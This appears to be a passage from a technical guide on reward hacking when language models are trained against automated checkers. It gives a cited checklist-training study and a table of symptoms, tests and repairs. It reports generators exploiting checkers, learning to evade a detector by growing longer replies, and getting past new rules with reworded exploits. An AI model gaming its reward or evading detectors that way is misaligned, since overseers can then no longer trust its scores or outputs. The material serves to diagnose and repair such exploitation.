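Discarding flagged outputs fails in different ways. In one run, the detector threw out more than half the outputs, so the few exploits it missed dominated what was left. The generator may also learn to evade the detector. In another failed run, responses became much longer, and the language-model detector was least accurate on long responses.

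### Separating the best outputs

When training gets close to its limit, most outputs score highly, so the checker's errors on high-scoring outputs matter most. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. The best policy then gives 63% of its probability to the top-scoring tenth of outputs and less than 1% to the bottom half. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that a reward which ranks only the best outputs correctly can still train a generator well.

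To improve that ranking, they had GPT-4.1 compare two responses and add criteria that separated them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting checklists. On medical questions, the trained model beat a stronger version of the same model 21.7% of the time with the initial criteria and 22.4% after one comparison of good responses. The win rate rose to 26.5% after one comparison of excellent responses, and to 34.4% after four comparisons among varied excellent responses. Exploitation also started later, but it still appeared. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the winners, which may have inflated the gains, though scores also rose on HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors.

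For a yes-or-no constraint, the equivalent is to have people label the replies the checker scores highest, say above 0.99, and add any violations to the training data.

### Symptoms and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's pass rate rises while the reference judge's falls | The generator exploits the checker | People read replies that only the checker accepts | Label those replies, retrain the checker and return to an earlier checkpoint |
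| Both pass rates rise, but people find the replies worse | The judges share an error, or the constraint omits something | People read replies that both judges accept | Change the reference judge or rewrite the constraint |
| A strange or empty pattern spreads | The checker accepts degenerate text | Measure the FAR for that pattern on several hundred prompts | Reject the whole class of text with a rule |
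| A reworded exploit follows each new rule | The rule covers the wording but not the meaning | Paraphrase the blocked text and measure the FAR | Retrain on varied paraphrases |
| The generator avoids a subject after a repair | The checker now rejects good replies on it | Rescore replies that people approved | Add satisfying examples on that subject |
| Exploits spread despite penalties | The penalty is too small or the detector misses too many | Compare the average reward of exploits and honest failures | Raise the penalty or improve the detector |
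| The reward stops changing early | Most groups get identical scores | Count the groups in which every output passes or fails | Use harder prompts or a graded score |
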